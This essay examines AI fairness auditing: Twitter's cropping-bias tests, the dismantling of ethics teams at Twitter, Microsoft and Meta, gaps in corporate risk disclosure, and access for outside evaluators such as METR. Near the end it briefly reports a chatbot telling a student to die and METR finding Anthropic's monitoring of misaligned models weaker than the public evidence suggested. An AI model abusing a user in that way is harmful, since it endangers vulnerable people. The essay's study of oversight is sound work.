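Twitter had tested its image-cropping algorithm for bias before launch. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explained that the company had put two faces side by side, recorded which one the algorithm preferred, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. The company found no racial or gender bias, but a test of that size can easily miss a moderate preference. If the algorithm had favoured white faces 54% of the time, 200 pairs would have produced a statistically significant result only about one time in five.

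Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, all at Twitter, ran a larger test in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). Two of them came from the company's machine-learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, formerly of Accenture. The three compared 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photographs for each combination of race and gender. They measured whether the algorithm chose each group equally often, which is much the same as comparing selection rates in the loan model. The table converts the results Twitter reported in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) into shares and ratios.

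| Comparison | Chosen more often | Chosen less often | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women, 58% | Men, 42% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | White, 54% | Black, 46% | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | White, 57% | Black, 43% | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | White, 52% | Black, 48% | 0.92 |

A library that applied the four-fifths threshold would have passed the overall comparison by race and flagged the one between white and Black women. The results also depended on how the test was set up. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately before comparing them, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men. A user who tried 92 pairs on a white background also found a preference for Black faces. The researchers suspected that the algorithm was responding to contrast, since most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, but they didn't prove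 it.

Even a small preference could have a large effect because the algorithm always chose the highest-scoring point. If one face scored slightly above another, everyone who shared the photograph would get the same crop. There was less evidence for the complaint that the algorithm focused on women's bodies. In samples of 100 photographs of each gender, no more than three crops missed the head, and these usually centred on something like the number on a sports shirt.

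Yee and colleagues compared six designs, including letting users choose the centre of the crop, and favoured showing the whole photograph where possible. They didn't recommend adjusting the algorithm until the percentages were equal. They argued that this wouldn't solve the problem, because software can't understand what a crop will mean to the people who see it, and because users should decide how to present themselves. Academic criticism of fairness tools directly informed their recommendation, as they cited the framing trap, the mistake of leaving out part of the system that produces a result.

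By then Twitter had already promised to rely less on automated cropping. Its chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, and chief design officer, Dantley Davis, made the promise on 1 October 2020, when the company's own tests still showed no bias. Twitter began trying out uncropped photographs in March 2021 and gave them to all mobile users in May, the month it published the larger test.

The fairness measurement therefore can't have caused the original promise. It may have made the promise harder to abandon, and it gave the ethics team evidence for removing the algorithm from most photographs instead of repairing it. Public complaints and two executives with authority over the product seem to have mattered more. The change was also fairly easy for Twitter, since users who tried uncropped photographs liked them and the company didn't give up a source of revenue. A bank that found bias in its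 loan model would usually face a more expensive choice.

Twitter also published its code, which let outsiders look for problems that the company had missed. *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, by one of these outsiders, compared pictures of cheap and expensive things and found that the algorithm favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design researcher, called the release of the code a step forward but said companies also needed internal "bias and harms teams", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

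### When the teams were cut

Twitter lost most of its machine-learning ethics team about 18 months after it published the larger cropping test. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff the following week. Will Knight reported the team's removal in Wired's *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter's 'Ethical AI' Team* (2022). Musk said he had no choice about the layoffs as a whole because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day.

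In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team, which helped product teams turn the company's principles into designs. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023) that the team had shrunk from about 30 members at its peak in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. At that time, a Microsoft vice-president told staff that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, both there and in product teams.

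Schiffer and Newton also described a problem that the team identified but did not have the final say on. The team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could harm artists by copying their styles, and it suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched a trial without adopting the team's suggestions, but Microsoft said it had changed the product before launch to address the concerns. Outsiders had no record that could show which account was correct.

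Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, The Information reported. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. They may have done so, and specialists who work alongside developers may hear about problems sooner. But they also answer to managers whose main job is to release products, and interviews with practitioners suggest that raising a concern in that position can be risky.

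Some of the tools outlasted the teams. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had created the Responsible Innovation toolkit, which Crockett and colleagues ranked first among 77. Anyone who had a copy could still use its exercises after March 2023, but the people who had helped Microsoft's designers apply them were gone. Fairlearn's own contributors continued to release new versions. The office responsible for the Responsible AI Standard survived and continued to support it.

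Twitter's code was still available in 2024, but its last update was in October 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Development had therefore stopped a year before the layoffs, perhaps because the project was finished. Job cuts are more likely to weaken a company's review process than to bring back an algorithm it has removed, because reviews need staff every time a team proposes a new product, while a removed algorithm needs no maintenance.

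Meta released Llama Guard the month after it broke up its central ethics team. A company can evidently keep publishing toolkits without such a team, so the number it publishes is a poor guide to how much authority its ethics staff have.

### What companies choose to disclose

Nearly everything known about the Microsoft cases comes from Microsoft. A company has more reason to describe a review that improved a product than one that its managers overruled. If a hundred reviews produced three changes, the company could publish only those three and leave outsiders thinking that reviews usually work.

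Microsoft has published a transparency report on responsible AI every year since 2024. In the first, the company said its Sensitive Uses programme had received more than 900 cases since 2019, including nearly 300 in 2023. These figures are good evidence that employees use the programme. Judging whether it changes products would also require knowing how many projects the reviewers refused, delayed or altered, and how many went ahead despite their objections.

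Legal duties to disclose don't necessarily fill this gap. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must report risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable if they mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents of harm involving AI to the filings of the companies responsible. In half of the incidents, the company hadn't disclosed that type of risk in its filings before the incident or in the next one. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

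The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. For example, Alphabet had warned investors about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

The figure of one half depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. They used 24 types. Language models did most of the sorting, and a human coder who checked a sample agreed closely with the results. If a company got credit for mentioning any AI harm, 26% of the incidents would still count as missed. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that the filings record risks to companies better than harms to other people, as one would expect under a rule written for investors.

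Disclosure can still change what companies do. The same paper cites research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings, and another study in which AI companies narrowed gaps in their error rates after an independent audit published them. In both cases, the companies couldn't leave out unfavorable results.

Outside evaluators can also examine material that a company hasn't published. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently within an agreed scope,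 and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows why evaluators need access to unpublished material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, it judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator who wanted to know whether fairness tests had changed a product would need different records, such as test results from before each release and the names of the people who approved it.

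Former employees can also contradict a company's reports, though they usually have less evidence to show. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson knew how the company produced its reports but may have had personal reasons for criticising it, while OpenAI had an interest in defending itself. An evaluator with access to release records could check whether the company had delayed any products, and why.
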